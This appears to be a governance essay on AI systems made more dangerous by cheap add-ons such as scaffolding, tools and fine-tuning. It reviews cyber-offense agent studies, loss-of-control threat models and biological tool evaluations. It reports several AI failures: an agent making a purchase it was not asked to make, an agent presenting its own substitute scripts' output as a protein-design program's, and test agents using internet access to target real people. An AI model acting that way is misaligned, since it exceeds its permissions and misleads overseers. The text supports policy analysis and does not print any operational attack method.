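# Governing AI capabilities that become dangerous through cheap add-ons

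## Base systems, cheap add-ons and the two kinds of trigger

Many products are safe or only mildly risky as sold, but become dangerous once somebody adds an inexpensive part. A camera drone becomes a weapon when a soldier hangs a grenade under it. An AI model that answers questions becomes a system that can act online when a programmer gives it a web browser, passwords and an instruction to keep trying. Governments and companies that want to prevent harm from such products have to decide when their rules should start to apply. They could start when the maker builds the product, when the maker releases it, when somebody alters it, or when somebody uses the altered version.

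A *base system* is the model, machine or product as its maker releases it, before anyone adds to it. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" for the product of the first stage of training, which is earlier than what is meant here. It also distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. If a company sells the whole of ChatGPT, all of it is the base system, including web access, but if a company publishes only a set of weights, the weights are the base system and everything else is an add-on.

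An *add-on* is anything someone adds to a base system after release that changes what the system can do. Four kinds matter here. *Scaffolding* is software around a model that lets it plan, act in steps, keep notes and retry. *Tool access* is a model's ability to operate external software, accounts or machines within the permissions it has. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, at a small fraction of the original training cost. A *physical payload* is whatever a machine carries.

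*PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can train other models further, describes scaffolding as a loop. The software shows the model the current state of the task, checks its reply for any request to use a tool, carries out the request, adds the result to the record and repeats. A model running in such a loop with tools is an *agent*. Bengio and colleagues count the tools as part of the scaffolding. I think the two are better kept separate, because anyone can write a loop, but a tool often belongs to an organisation, such as a bank, an email provider or a laboratory, that can refuse the connection.

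Fine-tuning differs from both because it makes a lasting change to the model's weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of adapting a trained model by, among other things, what changes and how long the change lasts. A prompt or a retrieved document changes only the context in which the model answers, for one request or for as long as the operator keeps it in place. An inspector with a copy of the weights could therefore in principle discover that somebody had fine-tuned them, but would find no trace of a scaffold.

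### What makes an add-on cheap

Part of what makes an add-on cheap is its price. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also cite a fine-tune that reportedly cost about $10,000, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models on the output of a stronger model. The first figure is more than ten thousand times the second.

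Time and skill matter as well as price, because a cheap add-on is of little use to someone who would need years of study to use it. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) described fine-tuning as work that takes technical expertise and resources. In *PostTrainBench*, two years later, an AI agent does the work itself, with a limit of ten hours on a single data-centre chip, so software now supplies some of that expertise.

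Add-ons also differ in whether they are freely on sale. Sellers have no reason to ask what a buyer plans to do with public code, rented chips or hobby electronics. Other add-ons, such as a military explosive or a working login to a bank's payment system, cost little but are hard to get. Their sellers or owners control who gets them, whether or not any AI rule exists.

Researchers compare AI add-ons by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. An add-on with a gain of five improves a model as much as training it with five times the computation would. Engineers measure training computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation.

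These are all costs to the person converting the system. The maker's spending doesn't count, because it has already happened. Somebody who downloads a model gets the benefit of its training for free, and somebody who buys a drone gets the motors, the battery and years of work on flight control for the retail price. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes a few. A rule based on who can afford to train a model will therefore identify the makers but miss the far more numerous people who are able to convert one.

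If the add-on instead costs nearly as much as building the dangerous thing from nothing, the base system contributes little, and a sensible regulator would watch the add-on. The useful measure is *uplift*, which is how much better a person or agent performs a harmful task with a system than with what was already available. A conversion can be cheap but yield no uplift, and then its low cost is no reason for a rule.

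### The chain from training to use

Five steps lead from the maker to the harm. A developer trains a model and then releases it, someone modifies it by fine-tuning, someone connects it to scaffolding and tools (or, with a machine, fits a payload), and someone uses it. The same person may do the last three in an afternoon. Srikumar and colleagues, who mapped the companies involved in these steps, warn that the sequence is not fixed, since fine-tuning may never happen or may happen several times. A firm can also fine-tune a published model and publish the result, which then becomes the base system for the next person.

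The decision at the second link, whether to host a model or release its weights, mostly determines who can see how the model is used and who can stop it. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's computers, and customers use it over a network. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the provider of a hosted model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and another party can fine-tune that copy or build it into an agent with tools without the developer's knowledge.

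*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outsiders found an update excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosted model can also return after an interruption, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in July 2026 after the US government lifted export controls on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

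| Link | Hosted model: who can see it and stop it | Open-weight model: who can see it and stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer sees and controls it; a cloud company renting out the chips can see how much computation the customer uses and can refuse service | The same |
| Release | The provider chooses the customers and can reverse the choice | The developer can hold the weights back or release them in stages, but cannot recall them |
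| Modification | The provider, if it offers fine-tuning at all, can inspect the training examples and refuse them | Only the person doing it, unless that person publishes the result on a site that can take it down |
| Connection | The provider sees requests arriving; the owner of each tool sees a login and can refuse it | The owner of each outside tool, and otherwise nobody but the user |
| Use | The provider can spot a pattern and close the account | Victims, police and the platforms where results appear, generally afterwards |

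The contrast is real, but less clear-cut than a table makes it look. A provider sees the requests it receives and the answers it returns, but the scaffold may run on the customer's own machine, and the provider can't see what the customer does with the answers. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful output by breaking a request into smaller steps, which is also what a scaffold does with any long task. And if a thief copied a hosted model's weights, the model would become something close to an open-weight one without its maker deciding to release it.

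*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some indirect signals of misuse that the developer of an open-weight model can still use: identifying marks inside the weights that let the developer trace altered copies, checks on the altered versions that people post in public, and patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. These can reveal a kind of misuse but will rarely identify a particular misuser, who has no need to post anything. Websites that distribute models can delete a dangerous one, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it.

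Manufacturers of off-the-shelf drones, like developers of open-weight models, have little control over what buyers add to them. The large difference is that a fine-tuned model costs almost nothing to copy, so everyone who downloads it can benefit from the skill and money that went into a single conversion, whereas each additional armed drone requires another drone and payload.

### Where a trigger can sit

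A *trigger* is the condition that brings a legal or company safeguard into force. A *capability-based trigger* depends on what a system can do, or could do with foreseeable add-ons, regardless of how it is used. For example, a company might test a new model, find that it can break into a well-defended network, and therefore tighten access for every customer. A *deployment-based trigger* depends on who uses the system, how, where and with what additions. Under such a trigger, the same model might carry no special duty until an operator connected it to the controls of a power station. Export law has a long-standing example, the *end-use control*, which applies because of the buyer or the purpose even if the item is not on any control list.

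A capability-based trigger normally belongs at the training or release stage, while one identifiable developer still holds the model, and a deployment-based trigger belongs later, when the model is modified, connected to other systems or used. To apply a capability-based trigger honestly, testers need *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and they need to include add-ons because few serious users will run the bare model.

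Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, draw a similar line between regulating models and regulating uses, though they favour a third course, regulating the large companies that build the models. Their distinction does not exactmatch the one between triggers, because a rule that applies above a certain number of FLOP regulates the model but uses computation only as a stand-in for capability. Capability also depends on more than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that much of it now comes from scaffolding and from the computing power used while the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several recent proposals that reflect the same intuition and would judge the deployed system's capabilities rather than the computation used in training. A capability-based trigger can therefore also apply after add-ons are attached, provided somebody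 tests the assembled system.

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. It can restrict harmless systems, or it can bring safeguards into force only after the harm.

The first error harms people who are hard to identify. Open-weight models let people with little money adapt a system to a neglected language or to medical note-taking, and let a clinic keep its records on its own machines. A rule that stops a release because of what a few people might add takes these uses away from everyone else. The harm from the second error is easier to picture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police take up each case in turn, and the developer whose model made the frauds possible does not necessarily face any consequence.

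Moving a trigger earlier tends to reduce one of the two errors and increase the other. The choice of what to measure matters separately, because a poor measure can produce both errors at once, by missing a small model that reasons well and catching a large one that other models have surpassed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a trade-off for whoever drafts the rule. Criteria that describe what a system does are well targeted but rely on companies' own reports, which a regulator cannot easily verify. Mechanical thresholds are easy to verify but may cover too much or too little.

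The errors also differ in how reversible they are. A developer who needlessly holds a model back can release it a month later, losing a month's benefits, but nobody can take back published weights. Barnett therefore counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to become so, and urges governments to act early because they may get no clear warning before it is too late. The asymmetry is a good argument for caution at release. But the test has to take the price of the add-on into account, because a great many models could become dangerous with enough money and further training.

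Even with such a limit, an early trigger requires people to judge a combination that does not yet exist. Testers can try a model with the scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning methods they know about, but if the model is open-weight, people will still be running it years later with add-ons written after the tests. Waiting for the combination to appear removes the guesswork, but officials may never see it, because a person can assemble it at home from a downloaded model and public code without reporting it to anyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that users also generally have little ability to detect dangerous properties that training has built into a model.

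## How much scaffolding and extra computation add

A language model by itself takes in one piece of text and returns another. This is enough for a question with a short answer, but Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) observe in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that it works badly for jobs that have several parts, call for trial and error, or run long enough to require notes. Scaffolding lets the model keep notes and try again, which takes extra computation. Anyone who can run a model can add both scaffolding and computation, so whoever judges the model before its release needs some idea of how much difference they make.

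### From answering to acting

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple agent as two nested loops. The inner loop is the usual scaffolding loop, in which the model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model reads the results before writing the next command. After each round, an automatic checker tests whether the agent has solved the task. The agent stops when it has, or after a fixed number of rounds, N. The model itself is unchanged and still turns text into text, but its text now has effects on a computer, and the results come back as more text.

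If N rounds pass without success, the outer loop wipes the record and starts again, up to k times. A language model's output is partly random, so a second attempt usually takes a different path. A user can pay for longer attempts (a larger N) or more of them (a larger k).

More complex scaffolds make better use of extra computation. Davidson and colleagues describe two examples. After an attempt, Reflexion asks the model how it could have done better and puts the answer into the next prompt. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) treats possible courses of action as branches of a tree, scores each branch on the results so far, and further explores branches with high scores.

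Retrying is useful mainly when someone can tell which attempts worked. A person who asks for ten essays has to read them all to find the good one, but a computer can immediately check whether a program passes its tests, so nine failed programs waste only the computation that produced them. Wei and colleagues argue that cybersecurity is unusually well suited to retrying because an intruder generally knows whether the intrusion succeeded. A successful intrusion can also pay enough to justify spending a lot on computation.

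### Counting success when an agent can try again

The standard measure for an agent with several attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Testers run the agent n times on a task, count the c runs that succeed, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked from the n recorded ones are all failures.

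Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. Its score at one attempt is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. There are 220 ways to pick three of the twelve runs, and 84 of them contain only failures, so its score at three attempts is 1 − 84/220, or 62%. Its score at ten attempts is 100%, because only nine runs failed and any ten must include a success. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

That average can hide how much retries would help. One agent might solve every task half the time, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at one attempt, so a tester can't tell them apart from that score. With twelve recorded runs per task, the first scores 91% at three attempts, while the second still scores 50% and would do so after a thousand. Retries help only on tasks that an agent solves some of the time.

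Even where retries help, each one adds less than the one before. Wei and colleagues note that success over k attempts often follows a curve of the form e^(−a/k^b), with a and b positive. If a were 0.54 and b were 0.5, one attempt would succeed 58% of the time, four attempts 76% and sixteen attempts 87%. Quadrupling the number of attempts, and so the cost, would add 18 percentage points the first time and 11 the second.

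### Compute-equivalent gain

An agent's higher score on a programming test is hard to compare with a higher score on a test of factual knowledge, or with the improvement from training a bigger model. Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain to put them all on one scale. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to train an unenhanced model to the enhanced model's score.

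Davidson and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5 running inside a scaffold called LATS. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it outperformed GPT-4 given only a few solved examples. They estimate that OpenAI used about ten times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3.5, so matching the agent without the scaffold would take more than ten times GPT-3.5's training computation. The scaffold required no further training, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

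Paying 80 times as much per answer would ruin a company that answers millions of requests a day, but it is affordable for someone who cares about a single problem. If a plain answer costs one cent, that person pays 80 cents. By comparison, the computation to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, according to an estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite.

Their estimates for four methods give an idea of the range:

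| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing one with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other simple tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | No change |

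Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Where a method needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures date from 2023 and describe the models of that time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published scores, which often yielded only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single number. The gains also depended on the test. The tool-using model in the last row matched models with over 20 times as much training on some tests but showed no significant gain in translation, although a translator was one of its tools.

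More seriously, compute-equivalent gain can't be measured where scaffolding matters most, which is when it gives a model an ability the model did not have before. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent, built from several copies of GPT-4 and laboratory equipment, that planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A bare language model can't do that at all, so there is no C′ to estimate. A list of compute-equivalent gains therefore leaves out such cases.

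### A smaller effect on GPT-4 agents

In 2024 a team of evaluators assembled 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering research questions and a few cybersecurity tasks, and changed one part of the agent at a time.

The evaluators began with GPT-4 after only the first stage of its training, running in a very simple loop, and it solved 5% of the tasks. The same loop solved 30% with the version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had been further trained to follow instructions and use tools. That jump was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the team's best scaffold. The evaluators then improved the scaffold by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and finally having the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a separately trained model rated highest. Together, these changes raised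 the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Two well-known public scaffolds did noticeably worse than the simple loop.

Most of the rise came from OpenAI's own training before release. If the base system is GPT-4 as OpenAI sold it, only the last eight points came from add-ons. If a developer publishes the weights from only the first stage of training, someone else can do the later training and get the larger gain.

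The contrast with the 2023 estimates is smaller than it looks. Designs such as Reflexion and LATS rely on submitting an answer, learning whether it was right and trying again, which the evaluators' tasks did not allow. The evaluators also tried only a few methods and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own service, so they expected further gains were possible. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that any scaffold multiplies what a well-trained model can do.

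### Five ways to improve a hacking agent for under $36

Wei and colleagues chose a setting in which an agent does learn whether it was right. They asked how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent without any outside help, including a stronger model or human expertise, so any improvement had to come from the model's own attempts. This restriction makes it easier to tell how much of the danger comes from the model, which is hard to do when an attacker supplies expert knowledge.

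Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model that is good at programming, in a public scaffold from which they removed the option of giving up. The tasks were capture-the-flag problems, in which a contestant examines files or a program to find a hidden piece of text. The problems came from three collections: NYU CTF, which has 200 from a university competition; Cybench, which has 40 from four other contests; and InterCode CTF, which has 100 from a contest for high-school students. The researchers dropped ten InterCode problems as unsolvable, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test.

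They tried five ways of improving the agent:

- They allowed more attempts, from one to ten.
- They allowed longer attempts, from 10 rounds to 30.
- After each failure, they had the model read the record of what went wrong and write new guidance for its next attempt.
- They fine-tuned the model on its own successes, 33 solved runs from the practice problems.
- They had the model redesign its own scaffold, keeping the designs that did best on the practice problems.

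More attempts and longer attempts raised success on all three collections, with diminishing returns. In longer attempts, the agent often got stuck issuing the same command over and over. Giving the agent new guidance after each failure worked better than plain retrying and required one extra call to the model.

Fine-tuning the model for five passes over just 33 examples improved its performance on unseen test problems, however many attempts it had. Ten passes made its attempts more alike, which lowered its score when it had many of them. Training a model heavily on its own successes therefore reduces the benefit of retrying. The redesigned scaffolds also beat the original, though results along the way were erratic.

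Wei and colleagues then fixed a budget of eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a rental cost of less than $36. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the 36 InterCode test problems with one attempt at each. The best method within the budget raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, or from 21 problems to roughly 29.

How much of that gain an attacker would get in practice depends heavily on whether the target can be reset. An attacker with a copy of a program on a private machine can fail a hundred times and begin again from the same point. A live system may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and its owner may notice. For live targets, Wei and colleagues count only the first attempt, which removes the advantage of retrying and of guidance based on earlier failures. The attacker can still prepare on practice problems, but this uses up a small budget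 quickly. The largest gains came with resettable targets, where the plain agent got one attempt and the improved agent got several, so part of the 40% comes from the extra attempts.

Solving eight or so extra problems from a high-school contest is also weak evidence about attacks on a company. But the attacker in the experiment had only a small budget and no web browser, and Wei and colleagues point out that real attackers could add tools, correct the prompts by hand or use better training methods. The experiment's strongest evidence is about testing practice. It shows that a published score for a fixed agent with a fixed number of attempts can be far below what the same model achieves for a few dozen dollars more.

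### Comparisons of agent software in 2026

In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen ran a starker comparison of 18 American and Chinese models, described in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). Each model attacked a realistic company network from a machine it was given, issuing commands one at a time with no menu of tools and no supporting software. Booz Allen scored the attacks from the network's logs rather than the models' own reports of success. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos got all the way through without starting from a stolen login. When the firm gave the 15th-ranked model a *harness* (scaffolding that includes tools and memory), that model matched the top-ranked one.

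Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, and that evaluators should measure the whole system. The result supports that conclusion, but it covers only one model with one harness. Professionals who build attack software can also write their own expertise into it, so the result may reflect their skill as well as the model's. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by barring outside help. If the harness contained much of the skill, a ranking of models would not have predicted the outcome. The firm also has a stake in the conclusion, since its report urges the United States to speed up work on AI for both attack and defence.

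Testing firms also find that the choice of scaffold matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold performed best on its hardest set of challenges, which suggests that some scaffolds did better than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has acknowledged that it did not tune its tests to open-weight models and may have slightly underestimated them, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The tests also couldn't distinguish a model that lacks hacking skill from one that loses track of a long plan. That distinction matters because a scaffold can record a plan and what has been tried, but it can't easily supply the skill.

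### Whether stronger models need scaffolding less

Claude Mythos did with a bare command line what a much weaker model could do only with a harness. This suggests that scaffolding partly makes up for what a model lacks and should add less as models improve. Davidson and colleagues found an earlier hint of this when they re-examined step-by-step prompting with data on more recent models and saw smaller gains. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, so this former add-on is now built in.

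AISI's most recent results show the same pattern, up to a limit. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks of this kind, but not in Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

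The models received only an objective. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's finding that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and "built or repaired their own tools". A few years ago, a programmer would have had to build some of this into the scaffold. An agent that writes its own tools during a task blurs the line between the base system and the add-on, because the tools were never a separate product that anyone could have inspected or refused to sell.

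The successful runs also make retries look less important. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least about 78% on a single attempt, at 95% confidence. An attacker with that success rate doesn't need a target that can be reset. But Zero Energy was easier to attack than a live network. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody watching it or responding. Zorz also reports that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

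The results can't show that scaffolding has stopped mattering, because the test compared models, not scaffolds. Once a model succeeds every time, a better scaffold can't raise its score and could only make the runs faster or cheaper. According to Zorz, AISI expects that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI thinks even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

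This evidence best fits a pattern in which the tasks that scaffolding helps with change as models improve. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough, since a weak model can't make use of a chance to reflect on its mistakes. A stronger model can, and a scaffold may determine whether it succeeds at tasks just beyond its unaided reach. An even stronger model does those tasks without help, and scaffolding then helps it with harder ones. If that is right, the models most likely to surprise a regulator are those somewhat behind the leaders, which score modestly when tested without scaffolding and which people can already download.

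Unlike scaffolding, money spent on extra computation now buys more than it did, because stronger models can make use of long runs in which weaker ones got stuck. The GPT-4 agents of 2024 had a limit of 500,000 tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word) and had stopped improving by the time they reached it. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, nearly 150 times as many. The two teams may have counted tokens differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

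The runs were also cheap, with a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor, had needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for the same job. Long test runs on open-weight models, which no provider monitors, cost a fraction of what they cost on the leading closed models, according to The Decoder.

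## What changes when a model gets tools and permissions

Scaffolding lets a model work for longer, and tools determine what that work can affect. Some tools, such as a calculator for arithmetic or a protein design program for biology, raise a system's *skill*, meaning how well it does a task. Others, such as internet access, a password or a robot arm, extend its *reach*, meaning the people, accounts and machines it can act on.

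Compute-equivalent gain measures only skill, since it compares models' scores on the same test. It doesn't measure the effect of access that training can't provide, such as a login to somebody's bank account.

### Hazards that a skill test misses

In 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), cites the case. Because Operator could make payments, its misreading of the request led to a purchase, whereas a chatbot that made the same mistake would only have given an unhelpful answer.

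A model that writes persuasive letters gets the same score on a writing test with or without an email account, but it needs the account to send them to anyone. Some permissions also let a system gain more access or resources. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords, which lets it allocate computing power to itself or widen its own access.

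Testers have sometimes given models more reach than they intended. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet during hacking tests that it had told Claude were offline. A permission granted only to improve a model's skill can also extend its reach. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and some used it to target real people and organisations.

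A capability-based trigger that relies on tests in a sealed environment would give the same result before and after a model gets tools and permissions, so somebody has to examine that access separately.

### Limiting the connections

Stix and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system, and the resulting damage is severe and hard to contain. To prevent it, they advise whoever deploys a system to look first at its *deployment context*, meaning its job and its surroundings. A model that transcribes old documents for an army and a model that helps the same army choose targets work in the same surroundings, but a failure of the second could kill people. Stix and colleagues treat a context as high-stakes if a failure would do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to react, as in critical infrastructure, military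 operations and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

Tool access can be divided into *affordances*, the resources and opportunities a system has for acting on the world, and *permissions*, the actions it is authorized to take with them. A connection to a social media site is an affordance. With permission to read but not publish, the system can follow a discussion without joining it. The operator should ask whether the task needs the connection, work out every action it would make possible, and then grant only the permissions the task requires, which security engineers call *least privilege*. For example, an agent that sorts invoices may need to read one mailbox but not to send messages from it.

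Stix and colleagues focus on these outside factors because they doubt that anyone can yet write adequate capability thresholds for loss of control. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need, such as whether it would have to be able to copy itself, and about what those capabilities consist of. They also do not know how much of any capability would be too much. Companies have set thresholds for related abilities, but they measure them differently. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially accelerated AI development.

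Dangerous combinations of capabilities are harder to catch with thresholds that apply to one capability at a time. A system might fall just below the thresholds for deception and for hacking, yet be dangerous because it is fairly good at both.

This argument is strong for loss of control but weaker for hacking, where testers can measure how often a model succeeds in taking over a network. Stix and colleagues think an approach based on capabilities would be ideal, and offer theirs as a complement that officials can use now. They also expect their approach to come under pressure, because a system with less access is less useful. Least privilege also works only if the operator wants to restrain the system, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model will give it every permission available.

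### Tools that raise biological skill

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined a newly trained model with a web browser, a terminal for running code, and *connectors* (ready-made links to outside accounts such as Google Drive). Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk, a rating OpenAI defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product met this definition, but applied the rating and its safeguards as a precaution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) praised OpenAI for acting without such evidence.

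OpenAI attributed the High rating to gradual progress, although the timing suggests that the tools caused it. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it thought that a series of small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. The tests only partly separate the model's contribution from that of the tools, because OpenAI had changed both.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It found that the two performed about equally on tasks where retrieving and analysing several sources helped little, and that the agent did better where this helped a lot. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any newer model compared with it. But it had picked 15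 virology questions in the same way, without the emphasis on literature search, and the agent failed those just as o3 had.

An accident during testing supports the same conclusion. Partway through, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was using at the time fell below o3's. The samples were small, but together the results suggest that most of the agent's improvement over o3 came from finding and combining published information.

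A specialised biological tool, on the other hand, did not help the agent. SecureBio asked it to use a protein design program, but the agent could not install or run it. Instead, the agent wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

Later ratings suggest that the decision was due mainly to improvements in the models themselves, and that the tools, probably through better retrieval, brought it forward by a few weeks. The following month, OpenAI gave the same precautionary rating to gpt-5-thinking, a model rather than an agent product. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating its GPT-5.6 chat models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

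Whether testers should let a model browse the web depends on what they want to know. OpenAI regards an answer found online as contamination if the test is meant to measure reasoning, and it turned browsing off when it compared models on public hacking problems. That is sensible for hacking, because a real target has no published solution. In biology, a novice benefits equally from a correct answer whether the model worked it out or looked it up, so a test of the hazard should include the browser.

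SecureBio researchers have since tested language models with biological design programs in more detail. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a protein design job that could be misused. They split the job into a planning task and eight further tasks, and ran each model ten times on each. Eleven human specialists did three of the tasks without AI help. The paper omits the hazardous details.

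Seven models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused everything. Of the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Both always succeeded at finding information and choosing a suitable program. They usually managed to operate the design program too, though specialists with experience of such programs did better. The models wrote more complete plans than the specialists could in the hour they had. But every model was poor at devising a design strategy, which requires biological judgement, and none got full marks on that step in more than three runs out of ten.

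Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get full marks at least once on each of the eight steps. Multiplying its success rates together, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives it a chance of just under 3% of completing all eight flawlessly in one go. Even that estimate assumes some help, because the researchers supplied correct results from earlier steps and had already installed the software, a task ChatGPT agent had failed. The models tested were also well behind those of late 2026, so the percentage is out of date.

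Cai and colleagues show that a combination can be tested before anyone releases the language model. They did no laboratory work and did not measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Permissions offer less control over such combinations than over reach, since the design program in the study is free software that anybody can run. Most of the remaining control lies with the provider of the language model, which can refuse such requests or reserve them for vetted researchers.

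### A general model in a robot body

Tools can also extend a model's reach to physical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, making a chess move, watering plants and loading a washing machine. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could carry forward only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

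GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

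The body let the model move the piece or the beads, but it did not make any model better at chess or arithmetic. Moving them took abilities that a written test doesn't measure, such as judging distance and letting go of an object at the right moment. Reach and skill are therefore harder to separate in practice than in principle. A new connection can give an old skill real consequences, or it can fail because the model lacks another skill that nobody had needed to test. Only a test of the assembled system will show which has happened. Testing can start safely in simulation, though a real robot may behave differently.

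The models adapted to the body without fine-tuning, using only a little practice and their own notes. The hardware can be cheap too. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to an inexpensive robot arm and some brushes, and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture.

An operator could also set permissions by choosing the control software between the model and the machine. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models several robot bodies and a range of ways to control them, from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. Software that accepts only commands to walk to a particular place can reject a forbidden place, but it is much harder to predict where a stream of motor commands will lead.

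### Who grants the permissions

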